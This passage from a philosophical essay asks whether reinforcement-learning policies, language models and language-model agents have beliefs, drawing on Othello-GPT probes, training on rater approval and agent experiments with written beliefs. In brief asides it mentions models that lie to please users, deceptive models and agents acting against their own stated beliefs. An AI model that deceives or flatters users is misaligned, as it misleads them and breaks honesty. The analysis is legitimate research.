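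A network that adds an amount for the goal to an amount for the place will get this wrong. Moving the box from left to right raised the score by 2 when the goal was to fetch it, so the network will raise the score by 2 again, from +1 to +3, and go to the box. A network that multiplies the two amounts will get it right, because if "fetch" is +1, "avoid" is −1, left is −1 and right is +1, the product for the last cell is −1. The robot passes this test only if it combines what it has registered about the box with its goal as Whyte's formula requires. The glass tests whether a belief has parts, as Evans's constraint requires, and a robot could pass either test and fail the other.

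In 2019, Felix Hill and colleagues ran tests of this general kind on an agent in a simulated room. They trained it to follow short instructions that combined an action with an object, but withheld some of the combinations. The agent carried out many of the withheld instructions, and did better if it had trained with more objects and saw the room from its own moving viewpoint. The researchers also taught agents to find an object that was not of a named kind. Agents trained on only a few names were poor at doing this with other names, but those trained on more names did better. The agents trained on few names therefore had something closer to a list of learned opposites than to negation, though there was no sharp line between the two.

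An instruction sets a goal, so these results mainly concern the structure of the agent's goals. They also come from agents that received instructions in words, which may have made it easier to learn separate parts.

More recent failures are harder to interpret. The policies trained on sliding puzzles in 2025 failed on new pictures, although the rules stayed the same. But a new picture is an unfamiliar part rather than a new combination of familiar parts, and a person doesn't fail Evans's constraint because she can't think about something she has never encountered. The robot policy in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) faced a fairer test, with familiar objects in new places. It usually failed, but the edits that made it succeed more often suggest that a habit was overriding information it already had. Failure on a withheld combination therefore doesn't prove that a policy lacks the parts.

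Passing a recombination test can also mislead. The maze policy could register cheese almost anywhere in the maze, although in training the cheese was always near one corner. Its network applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so whatever detects cheese in the corner will detect it elsewhere. The engineers built in this much recombination before training started. The ability is still real, but it tells us little about whether the policy can recombine anything else.

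Interventions could supply the evidence Evans wanted. In the robot with two cupboards, we could copy the pattern for the glass from one run into another and leave the pattern for the place alone. If the robot then went to the same cupboard as before but changed its grip, the two patterns would be separate in the robot itself and not only in our description of it.

### Thermostats and building controllers

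An ordinary thermostat fails even Carruthers's version of the constraint. Its coil registers that it is cold, but no part of the coil stands for the room and could combine with anything other than a temperature. *E. coli* also fails, because nothing beyond its receptors can distinguish one food from another. Bees and baboons pass. So the weaker constraint draws the line roughly where proponents of the liberality objection want it, although an animal such as a frog that only ever registers "fly there" is a borderline case.

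The generality constraint excludes thermostats only because they are simple. Consider a control system for a building with ten rooms, which records whether each room is hot, damp or smoky. It can represent all 30 combinations of room and condition, so it meets Evans's own constraint for everything it can represent. No experiment has shown that a bee or a baboon does the same. If we insist on this strong version, we risk excluding most animals and admitting the control system, whereas Carruthers's weaker version admits bees, baboons and the control system.

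A defender of the constraint could say that the controller doesn't really think about rooms, because it can use the information only for the few responses its engineers gave it. But this objection is about how the system uses its states, and we can make it without mentioning their parts. A jay whose 100 memories had no parts would still search for worms or peanuts depending on which it wanted, and it would be wrong whenever the food had gone.

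## Whether the criterion can be applied to text-trained language models

A text-trained language model that can write "the kettle is empty" and "the bath is hot" can also write "the kettle is hot" and "the bath is empty", so the generality constraint is unlikely to exclude it. Success semantics is harder to apply, because we have to decide what counts as an action by the model and what counts as success. Ramsey offers little help, because his account was of beliefs like the chicken's, and he dealt separately with beliefs expressed in words.

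### Predicting the next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) explains that the model first turns each token into a list of numbers, which is the same wherever that token appears. Each layer then updates these lists with information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "sat" may reflect that a cat did the sitting. The model calculates the probabilities from the final list for the last token.

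In the first stage of training, called pre-training, engineers give the network the start of an existing text and compare its probabilities with the token the writer put next. The penalty is

−log P(the writer's next token)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave that token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1. Training changes the weights to reduce the average penalty.

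To apply Whyte's formula, we need an action. The nearest thing to one in pre-training is giving a token a high probability, but this is hardly an action because it affects nothing outside the network. The text is already written, so the next token is the same whatever the network predicts. When people use the trained model, a separate program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The output is now more like an action because it can affect whoever reads it, but it no longer has the success condition from pre-training, which was to match the writer's next word.

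We also need several desires to separate a belief from an urge. Pre-training strengthens whatever led to good predictions, much as reward strengthened whatever won points at Pong, so we might say that the network wants to predict the next token, but that would be its only desire.

### Three seconds or three months

Goldfish can remember what they have learned for months, but many people think they forget everything after three seconds. Suppose that in the training text, the sentence beginning "A goldfish can remember things for about three" ends with "seconds" 80% of the time and "months" 20% of the time.

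| Probability of "seconds" | Probability of "months" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.41 |

The network in the first row assigns probabilities that match the writers, which gives it the lowest possible average penalty. The network in the second row favours the truth, and its average penalty is almost five times as high.

When a language model predicts "seconds" after "Goldfish forget everything after three", the prediction succeeds if and only if the writer's next word is "seconds". By Ramsey's criterion, the state behind the prediction is therefore about the text. If goldfish did forget everything after three seconds, but people wrote what they write now, the same prediction would succeed just as often. By contrast, a chicken that eats a poisonous caterpillar gets sick regardless of what people have written about caterpillars, so the success of its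 behavior depends on the caterpillar itself.

The network could still benefit from tracking the facts, because it also has to predict biology textbooks and articles that correct the myth about goldfish memory, where "months" is the better guess. It might do this by combining a state that tracks how long goldfish remember with another that tracks how well informed the writer is. The first state would then help produce different predictions in different texts, much as a belief produces different actions when combined with different beliefs.

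Under Whyte's formula, we look for what this state contributes to success in all these cases. One candidate is that goldfish remember for months, and another is that well-informed writers say they do. The predictions would still succeed if the experts were all wrong, so the second candidate fits the formula better. The network may have a state that tracks a fact about goldfish, but its success depends on what people write about them, just as the Pong policy's success depended on the ball even though the policy relied on the opponent's paddle.

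### A board learned from transcripts

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player can place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore has to know the colours of the discs on the board to know which moves are legal.

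Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a network called Othello-GPT only to continue lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". It received no rules and no pictures of the board, but it learned to give legal moves a high probability. Every Othello game begins with one of four moves. When the researchers removed all the games with one of these four openings from the training data, the network did equally well on games with that opening.

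The researchers trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But a powerful probe might have recovered the list of moves and computed the board from it, so Li and colleagues also edited the activity to encode a different board. The network's predictions changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could produce it.

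Two lines of squares illustrate what such an edit should do. Suppose it is Black's turn and no other line affects the moves in question.

- In row 4, C4 is black, D4 is white and E4 is empty. Black can play at E4, because this traps the disc at D4.
- In column D, D3 is empty, D4 and D5 are white, and D6 is empty. Black can't play at D6, because there is no black disc at the far end of the line.

If we edit the network's activity so that its state for D4 changes to black, E4 should become less likely, because a move there would no longer trap a white disc, and D6 should become more likely, because a move there would now trap D5 between two black discs. The effect of the state for D4 therefore depends on the states for other squares, so it isn't a command to make a particular move. This makes it a better candidate for a belief than the maze policy's cheese channels, which could equally well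 have been instructions to go to a certain square.

Suppose a second network chooses one player's moves and is rewarded only for winning. Like the first, it receives only lists of moves, and probes and edits reveal the same record of the board. The players announce their moves from separate rooms, an assistant updates a real board, and a referee counts the discs at the end. Early in the game, the assistant turns over a wrong disc and nobody notices.

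If the real board differs from the one the players have in mind, Othello-GPT's predictions will be just as good, because the players continue from the board they have in mind. The network that plays to win may lose, because the referee counts the discs on the real board. Success therefore depends on the real board for the network that plays to win, and on the board the players have in mind for Othello-GPT. If the players could see the real board and continued from it, Othello-GPT's predictions would get worse too. In normal games the two boards are the same, so a probe couldn't detect this difference.

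Both networks still have only one goal. If we could ask the second network to lose on purpose, and it used the same record of the board to choose bad moves, we would have better evidence of a belief. The number of rules it used to get from the board to a move wouldn't matter much, because if all the rules used the same record, that record would still have one success condition. Goldstein and Levinstein, however, think Othello-GPT's behaviour may be less psychological if, as has been suggested, it uses thousands of narrow rules.

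### Training on human approval

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, also distinguish success at modelling text from truth. They hold that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. If a man believes he is the head chef of a French restaurant and he isn't, he has made a mistake, but he has made none if he only imagines it. The standard for a pre-trained network's states is how well they help it to model the training text. A false but simple picture of the world might do this best, and its being false would not make it defective. Hofweber and colleagues therefore conclude that a pre-trained network has no beliefs, even if it represents the world.

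Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, warn against inferring how a system achieves a goal from what the goal is. Natural selection favours offspring, not truth, but people track the truth in some areas because it helps them survive. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a network trained to predict text can't track anything else, but it doesn't answer Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that such a network can. The comparison with natural selection is also limited, because a hunter who is wrong about where the deer are goes hungry even if everyone he knows agrees with him, whereas training doesn't penalise a network for being wrong about goldfish if the writers of its training text are wrong too.

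Most models that people talk to have had further training. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers train the model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if people reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the model's states are for. They think a camera, or training on text that the developers chose because it was true, could have the same effect. It isn't enough for the text to be true by accident.

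Training the model with rewards is one of the best replies to the problem with prediction, because the output no longer has to match what a writer put next. But Hofweber and colleagues admit that the reward may depend on what the raters believe. A rater who believes the myth about goldfish will prefer the answer "seconds", so the answer succeeds if and only if the rater approves of it. A reward that depended on the goldfish would avoid this. For example, a model could advise someone on how to train a goldfish to press a lever, and receive a reward only if the fish still pressed the lever a month later.

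Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. We ask it whether p is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and do the same for all the ways of saying no:

credence in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a model says yes with probability 0.4, says no with probability 0.1 and otherwise avoids the question, this measure puts its credence at 0.8. The measure is limited to what has been called revealed belief, because it fails if the model can lie. It also doesn't show that the model has a belief. We could calculate such a number for a purely pre-trained network, but it would reflect how people tend to answer that question in writing.

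### Four standards for an internal belief

Economists can find out how strongly a person believes something by paying her for accurate forecasts. Suppose she reports a probability x that it will rain, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If she thinks that the probability is 0.8, she can expect 84 cents for reporting 0.8 but only 80 cents for reporting 1, so it pays her to be honest. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They conclude that we should look inside the network for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

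- Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about settled facts that we would expect the model to know.
- Coherence requires it to be consistent when we rephrase a sentence, negate it or join it to another.
- Uniformity requires us to be able to read it in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use requires the model to rely on it, in the way that we would expect of a belief, when it decides what to output.

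Accuracy and coherence are not enough by themselves. In one test, probes that had identified true sentences more than 80% of the time fell to between 40% and 60% when researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence has a similar weakness, because what most Westerners believe may also be fairly consistent. Testing the state on common misconceptions would help. If it marks as false the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, it isn't simply tracking popular opinion, although it might still be tracking what scientists say.

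The evidence on uniformity is mildly negative, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that some models seem to encode truth differently for positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical standard that makes a state easier to find and interpret.

Success semantics does not require accuracy, because it allows a creature to have many false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy mainly because true beliefs would help to explain why models perform well, and they regard it as a starting point for finding false beliefs later. Of their standards, use is the closest to success semantics. They note that true beliefs would be as useful to a deceptive model as to an honest one, although their outputs would differ. This suggests a test like the one for the robot and the two cupboards, in which we ask a model whether goldfish remember things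 for seconds or for months and edit the state that seems to record the answer.

| Request | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | Months | Seconds |
| Give the false answer | Seconds | Months |
| Name the capital of France | Paris | Paris |

A model that passed this test would have one state that served two opposite goals. In an experiment similar to the first row, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and edited the activity that seemed to encode truth, to see whether its answer changed. An edit that only made the model more likely to say "seconds" could also produce the result in the first row, but it would not produce the result in the second.

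### Assertion as an action

This test treats an answer as an action, which is the most direct reply to the problem of what a language model does. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that people now do a great deal by producing text. They imagine a human who can act only through text, and see no reason to deny that she has beliefs and desires. If answering a question is an action, and the model wants to tell the truth, then answering "months" when asked how long goldfish remember things succeeds if and only if goldfish remember for months, so the success condition is again about goldfish.

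This reply is weak because the answer's success condition depends entirely on which desire we attribute to the model. If the model wants the user's approval instead, the same answer succeeds if and only if the user likes it. We also can't explain a desire to tell the truth without saying what it is for a sentence to be true, which already assumes much of the content we were trying to explain. Whyte avoided this circle by starting from basic desires, such as the desire for food, but a language model has no obvious equivalent. We could start instead from the user's success. A fish keeper who relies on the answer "months" will train her goldfish in spring and expect it to remember in summer, which works only if the answer is true. But the answer would then get its success condition from her desires, which wouldn't show that the model had any desires of its own.

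Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models assert anything. They argue that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on her intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". If it is a cricket bat, she has said something false, even if everyone else understands her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a language model has no such intention, so there is no fact about which kind of bat it means. On their view, readers give its outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, as they might with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to spell out a sentence.

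One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons is that the network encodes "bat" in the same way whether the text is about the animal or the cricket bat. This is true of the first list of numbers that represents the word, but later layers add information from the surrounding words, so the network can distinguish the two. Their other main reason is more serious. A community could have a language with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings, and happen to produce exactly the same texts. A network trained on those texts would end up with the same weights. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that any beliefs a language model had would be about which tokens go together. Success semantics supports this conclusion for a purely pre-trained network, because its predictions would succeed equally well in both communities.

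The argument is much weaker once a model's success depends on something besides text. If a robot that spoke this other language fetched what people asked for, the same words would send it to different objects, and it would succeed only if it went to the right ones. An output also doesn't need a meaning to be an action. A hen's peck has no meaning, but we can still ask what makes it succeed.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a language model's outputs could have meaning even if the model has no intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even though the photocopier has no intentions. Unlike a photocopier, a language model produces new sentences, but it takes its words from meaningful text and combines them in ways that people can understand, so its sentences could inherit meaning from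 that text.

Names that a model invents are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure and describe that person under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody had called him that before. On the usual theory, introducing a name requires an intention, so Lederman and Mahowald count such cases as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the reader, not the model, connects the name with Robespierre. That would explain why we can understand the text, but not how the model kept the description consistent.

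### Content without action

We could also avoid the problem by using a theory of content that doesn't mention action. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from such theories and argue that language models meet all of them:

- Their internal states carry information about the world.
- These states affect what the models output.
- The models reason with them in roughly the ways that people do.
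- The relations between the states match the relations between the things they represent.
- A process of selection produced them.

Othello-GPT supplies evidence for the first two conditions, and so do models trained on ordinary text. Probes could read where places are and when events happened from the activity of Llama-2 models. GPT-3 was trained only on text, but after a few examples that matched reddish colours to their numerical codes, it could often match bluish ones too. This suggests that it had learned how colours are related. But Goldstein and Levinstein also report that models have struggled with variants of a well-known logic puzzle, and that some have learned that A is B without being able to say that B is A.

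This is a strong case that language models represent things, but weaker evidence about exactly what they represent. A state that carries information about goldfish usually also carries information about what people write about goldfish. Different sets of things can have the same relations to one another, which is why Goldstein and Levinstein say that the fourth condition may need to be combined with others. The fifth raises the earlier difficulty again, because pre-training selects states for their contribution to predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it can select states that track the world as a means of doing so. That seems right for many states, but where popular writing and the facts disagree, a state that fits the writing gets the lower penalty.

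These conditions do not establish belief either. Goldstein and Levinstein think that nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. They quote Robert Stalnaker's version of this requirement, which is close to Whyte's formula.

### Whether behaviour is enough

According to interpretationism, which Dennett and Davidson both held, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. As Lederman and Mahowald present the view, a good explanation makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history. If we say that the model believes this, we can predict that it will describe Lu as someone who teaches students and reads French. If it then invents a post for Lu at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. We could in principle explain the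 same answers by the model's weights, but nobody could do the calculation by hand. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that interpretationists have a case for attributing beliefs to language models, although the case would fail if a model's answers were inconsistent enough.

Another explanation, almost as easy to use, is that the model writes whatever a writer who had described Lu in this way would write next. For a purely pre-trained network, this works better than attributing a belief. It lets us predict that the network will write "seconds" in a careless magazine article and "months" in a textbook, whereas attributing a single belief about goldfish would let us predict only one of these. If a model trained to answer questions says "months" however we ask, and advises fish keepers accordingly, attributing a belief to it works at least as well as the explanation about writers.

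The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also puts patterns of behaviour ahead of internal structure. On his account, believing something means having enough of the dispositions we associate with believing it. These include dispositions to say and do certain things, to draw certain conclusions, and to have certain feelings, such as surprise at being wrong. He allows for in-between cases, where someone has only some of these dispositions. A model that reliably said "months", and reasoned from it, would have many of the dispositions to speak and draw conclusions. We have no comparable evidence that it would feel surprise, so on this view it might well be an in-between case.

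Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability is the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a question's wording can change the answer a great deal. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent that wants to win at chess has no interest in the poem another is writing. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, some of which are lies. They don't find the evidence decisive, even though systems built on language models can now carry out long programming tasks.

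If each conversation is a separate agent, most of these agents do very little before the conversation ends, so we have few actions from which to work out what any one of them believes. But we can run the same model again from the same point with a different request, which we can't do with an animal. We can then test whether a state leads to the right answer when we ask for the truth and to a wrong one when we ask for a lie, which neither conversation could show alone.

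## Experiments on whether language-model agents act on what they represent

A language-model agent is a model trained on text, and often trained further by reward, that takes actions in an environment and receives the results. Suppose an agent has to find a red cylinder under one of four cups. It can lift a cup, or end the game by naming one. If it names cup 4, it succeeds if and only if the cylinder is under cup 4, regardless of what people have written about cups. This gives us an action to which we can apply success semantics, which we lacked when a network only predicted text. We can also change the agent's goal by changing its instructions, for example by asking for a green cylinder instead.

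A language-model agent, unlike a hen, can write down what it takes to be true before it acts. We can then compare what it wrote with what it does next, which is one way to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. If the two match, the written belief may have caused the action, or something else in the network may have produced both.

### Guessing between two cups

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, gave the cups task and many others to three small models that process both images and text. Before each action, the agent listed the answers it still considered possible, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The simulator had the rules of each game, so it could calculate the engineers' belief state, the exact probability of each answer given what the agent had seen. The researchers counted the evidence as sufficient once one answer reached 95%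 probability.

The agents had instructions to answer only when the evidence identified the answer, but they often answered too early. An agent that writes "Possible: cups 2, 4" and then names cup 4 seems to act against its written belief. If it instead writes "Possible: cup 4" too soon and then names cup 4, it acts on an overconfident belief. The table shows how often the agents answered with insufficient evidence in three tabletop tasks, before and after training.

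| Model | Line lists several answers: before | After | Line lists one answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.9% | 0.1% | 92.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.9% | 0.6% | 97.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.2% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

In training, the researchers rewarded each action according to how likely a teacher program with the exact probabilities was to choose it. After the agent had lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, lifting another cup scored about 0, while naming cup 4 scored about −7.4, even if the cylinder was there. The reward did not depend on what the agent wrote.

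After training, the agents succeeded in 42.7% of episodes on average, compared with about 29% for untrained agents that wrote the same kind of line. They did better mainly because they gathered more evidence before answering. Their lines did not become consistently more accurate, and each step revealed about as much as before.

### Impatience and reluctance

An untrained agent that guesses between two cups may still believe that the cylinder is under one of them. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and lifting a cup reduces the payoff by c. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average, while lifting one of the two cups shows where the cylinder is and is worth 1 − c. If c is above 0.5, guessing is better. The guess contradicts the agent's written belief only if we assume that the agent values being right more than finishing quickly.

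Whyte's formula requires us to consider belief and desire together, and this training may have changed the desire. That would explain why the agents waited longer although their written beliefs were no more accurate. We could test this by varying the penalties in the instructions. An agent that acts on its written belief should lift more cups when the penalty for a wrong answer is higher and guess sooner when lifting is penalized more, while its written belief stays the same.

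Training might also have made the agents less likely to answer in general. This can't be the whole explanation in the tabletop tasks, because the trained agents still answered on most turns when they had listed a single possibility. In Minesweeper and a search for a key among several rooms, however, training reduced how often Qwen3-VL-4B answered on turns with insufficient evidence, whether it had listed several possibilities (from 28.9% to 1.3%) or just one (from 71.6% to 6.5%). When it had listed just one, holding back was sensible given the evidence but went against what the agent had written. Sin and colleagues conclude that training teaches agents to act on their own beliefs, which fits the tabletop results much better than the Minesweeper and key-search results.

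### Whether the written line causes the action

The lines predict the answers well. When an agent answered after listing a single possibility, it gave that possibility as its answer at least 96% of the time, both before and after training. In the tabletop tasks, the trained agents gave 775 wrong answers despite having sufficient evidence, and in 688 of these cases the agent's line had already ruled out the right answer.

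In the same tasks, a trained agent that had listed one possibility answered on 78.6% of turns when the evidence was sufficient and on 78.5% when it was not. Its decision to answer therefore depended on what it had written and hardly at all on whether the evidence justified answering. We would expect this of an agent acting on a belief that may be false.

However, the agent reasons before it writes the line, and it can still see all its earlier actions and observations. It might settle on cup 4 while reasoning, and that reasoning might produce both the line and the answer. We could test this by stopping the agent after it writes "Possible: cup 4", changing the line to "Possible: cup 2", and removing the earlier reasoning. If the agent then names cup 2, the line affects its answer. If it still names cup 4, it chooses the cup without relying on the line.

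As with the robot and the two cupboards, we should repeat the edit with the opposite goal, so that the agent has to name a cup that does not hide the cylinder. This checks that the agent isn't treating the line as an instruction.

Sin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a reward for the accuracy of its lines alone. Its success rate was 24.6% on new games of the kinds it had trained on, compared with 24.5% for the untrained model. On simulated robot tasks, the success rate fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. If the lines controlled the actions, more accurate lines should have raised the success rate, unless this training failed to make them more accurate. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded both lines and actions. Two of the three models wrote accurate lines more often in games like those they had trained on, but succeeded no more often overall than with the reward for actions alone.

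### Acting from notes alone

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, make the written belief the agent's only record of the game. They run the model twice at each step. The first time, it receives its previous notes, its last action and the result, and writes new notes. They ask it not to write about future actions. The second time, it receives only the instructions and the new notes, and chooses an action. Anything it uses from its experience of the game must therefore be in the notes.

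The experiments tested three large models on five tasks, including Wordle, Twenty Questions and diagnosing a customer's faulty device. When the models relied on their own notes instead of the full history, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was often because the notes were wrong or left something out. One agent wrongly assumed that a secret code couldn't contain repeated characters, and others recorded things that had never happened. Such errors passed from one set of notes to the next, but the agents corrected them if a later observation contradicted them.

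We would expect false beliefs to affect behaviour in this way, and here we know that the notes contribute to the action. When agents wrote notes but could also see the history, they generally did better in the cases where relying on notes alone had lowered performance, which suggests that they used information missing from their notes. They also tended to work out the state of the game from scratch in their reasoning. A written belief can therefore control an agent's actions when the agent has no other information, but matter much less when it does. Sin and colleagues' agents could always see their history, so we can't assume that their lines had the same influence.

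Lidayan and colleagues also rewarded accurate notes in a game where the agent must find a three-character code. The notes earned a point if they listed exactly the characters still possible in each position. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 9.0 wrong guesses, compared with 10.8 when the researchers rewarded only the outcome and 9.7 for a trained agent that could see the full history. Rewarding accurate notes may have helped in this game but not in Sin and colleagues' experiment because the agents in the game had to act on their notes. But the tasks and training methods also differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

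Even if the notes cause the action, they might work as an instruction rather than a belief. We could check by keeping the notes the same and asking the agent to lose at Wordle on purpose. This would be easy because the agent receives its instructions separately from its notes.

### Training belief and action separately

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks to play text adventures. As the agent explores, one network writes claims about the game world, such as where a key might be, and gives each claim one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other network chooses the action based on the goal, the claims and the latest observation, without access to the earlier history. The researchers trained both networks on one type of game and tested them on three. The table shows average success rates.

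| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One network that sees the history, trained by reward | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| No training for the network that writes claims | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summaries instead of labelled claims | 39.4% | 45.3% |

The network that chooses actions did much worse when it received poorer claims, but the researchers trained it afresh for each version. The results therefore show that good claims help a network learn to act well. They are weaker evidence that any particular claim leads to the action that would succeed if that claim were true. To test that, we could change the label on "the key is in the box" from "possible" to "confirmed" and see whether the agent goes straight to the box.

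Using seven labels instead of two helped both models, so degrees of certainty seem to be useful to the agent. But the labels were not accurate as probabilities. Singh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of a claim and the truth (1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false). The score improved from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 after 14 steps, which is still worse than the 0.25 that results from giving every claim a probability of 50%. The score may be poor partly because the researchers counted "unknown" as a probability of about zero.

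Success semantics suggests another way to interpret the labels. The network that chooses actions might have learned to act on claims labelled "possible" in a way that would be right if 80% of them were true. For this agent, the label would then mean a probability of about 80%, whatever it means in English. We could estimate the figure as we did for the door, by finding the point where the agent switches from one option to another.

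In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for beliefs that later observations support. Their agent, ReBel, records whether it thinks each statement on a list about its surroundings is true, then reasons, then acts. If four of these judgments can be checked against the next observation and three match it, the agent gets a reward of 0.75 for that step. An agent that expects a key in a box and finds the box empty loses credit. If a judgment can't be checked until later, the credit goes to the step at which the agent recorded it.

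ReBel's reward depends on what the agent finds, which avoids the problem of a human rater who shares a popular misconception. Tang and colleagues also compare actions the agent took when it had recorded the same beliefs, which helps separate a bad choice from a false belief. ReBel succeeded in 93.2% of simulated household tasks and 75.1% of online shopping tasks, an improvement of up to 20.4 percentage points over a method that rewarded only the final result.

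These scores don't show that the recorded beliefs caused the actions, because ReBel also has access to its history when it acts. Learning to record facts accurately might have improved the network's internal processing, which could then guide its actions without the record. Editing the record under two opposite goals, as with the cups, would test whether the recorded beliefs affect the actions.

### Scores in unfamiliar games

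Sin and colleagues' small models did poorly in games unlike those they had trained on. In one set of these games, the agent sees a picture through a small window and can move the window up to 35 times before it has to identify, say, a type of fish. The best trained model solved 32.4% of the games, while a program with the exact probabilities solved all of them, in an average of 14.7 moves.

The trained models did better in the simulated robot tasks, which were also new to them. They succeeded 54% to 63% of the time, compared with 34% to 41% for untrained models that wrote the same kind of line. The difference between the two sets of tasks is probably due partly to how often each provides useful evidence. About one action in five produced evidence that the robot needed, but only about one move in twenty revealed anything useful about the picture. A low score can therefore come from an environment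 that provides little evidence as well as from a failure to act on beliefs.

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the program that connects the model to the task. When Sin and colleagues used a harness that rejected an agent's first answer and prompted it to check its evidence, the success rate of untrained models on the robot tasks rose by 6 to 11 percentage points. The models' weights were unchanged, so the gain can't have come from further training. In the experiments by Lidayan and colleagues, the harness also had to pass the notes from one step to the next. If an agent relies on such notes to keep track of a game, the best candidate for a belief may be a state of the whole system and not of the network alone.

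A high score in a game whose rules the agent had to discover would be better evidence of belief than a perfect score at Pong. The Pong policy could learn reflexes for that one game over many hours of practice, while an agent in an unfamiliar game has to find out what its moves do and use that information soon afterwards. But if the game has only one goal, we can't tell from the score whether the agent could use the same information to pursue a different goal.

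We could let an agent learn a game, then ask it to reach a different final position or to lose as quickly as possible. An agent with beliefs about what its moves do should be able to change its play at once, much as a rat stops pressing a lever when it no longer wants the food. If the agent had to explore the game again, its earlier success would be more like a habit.
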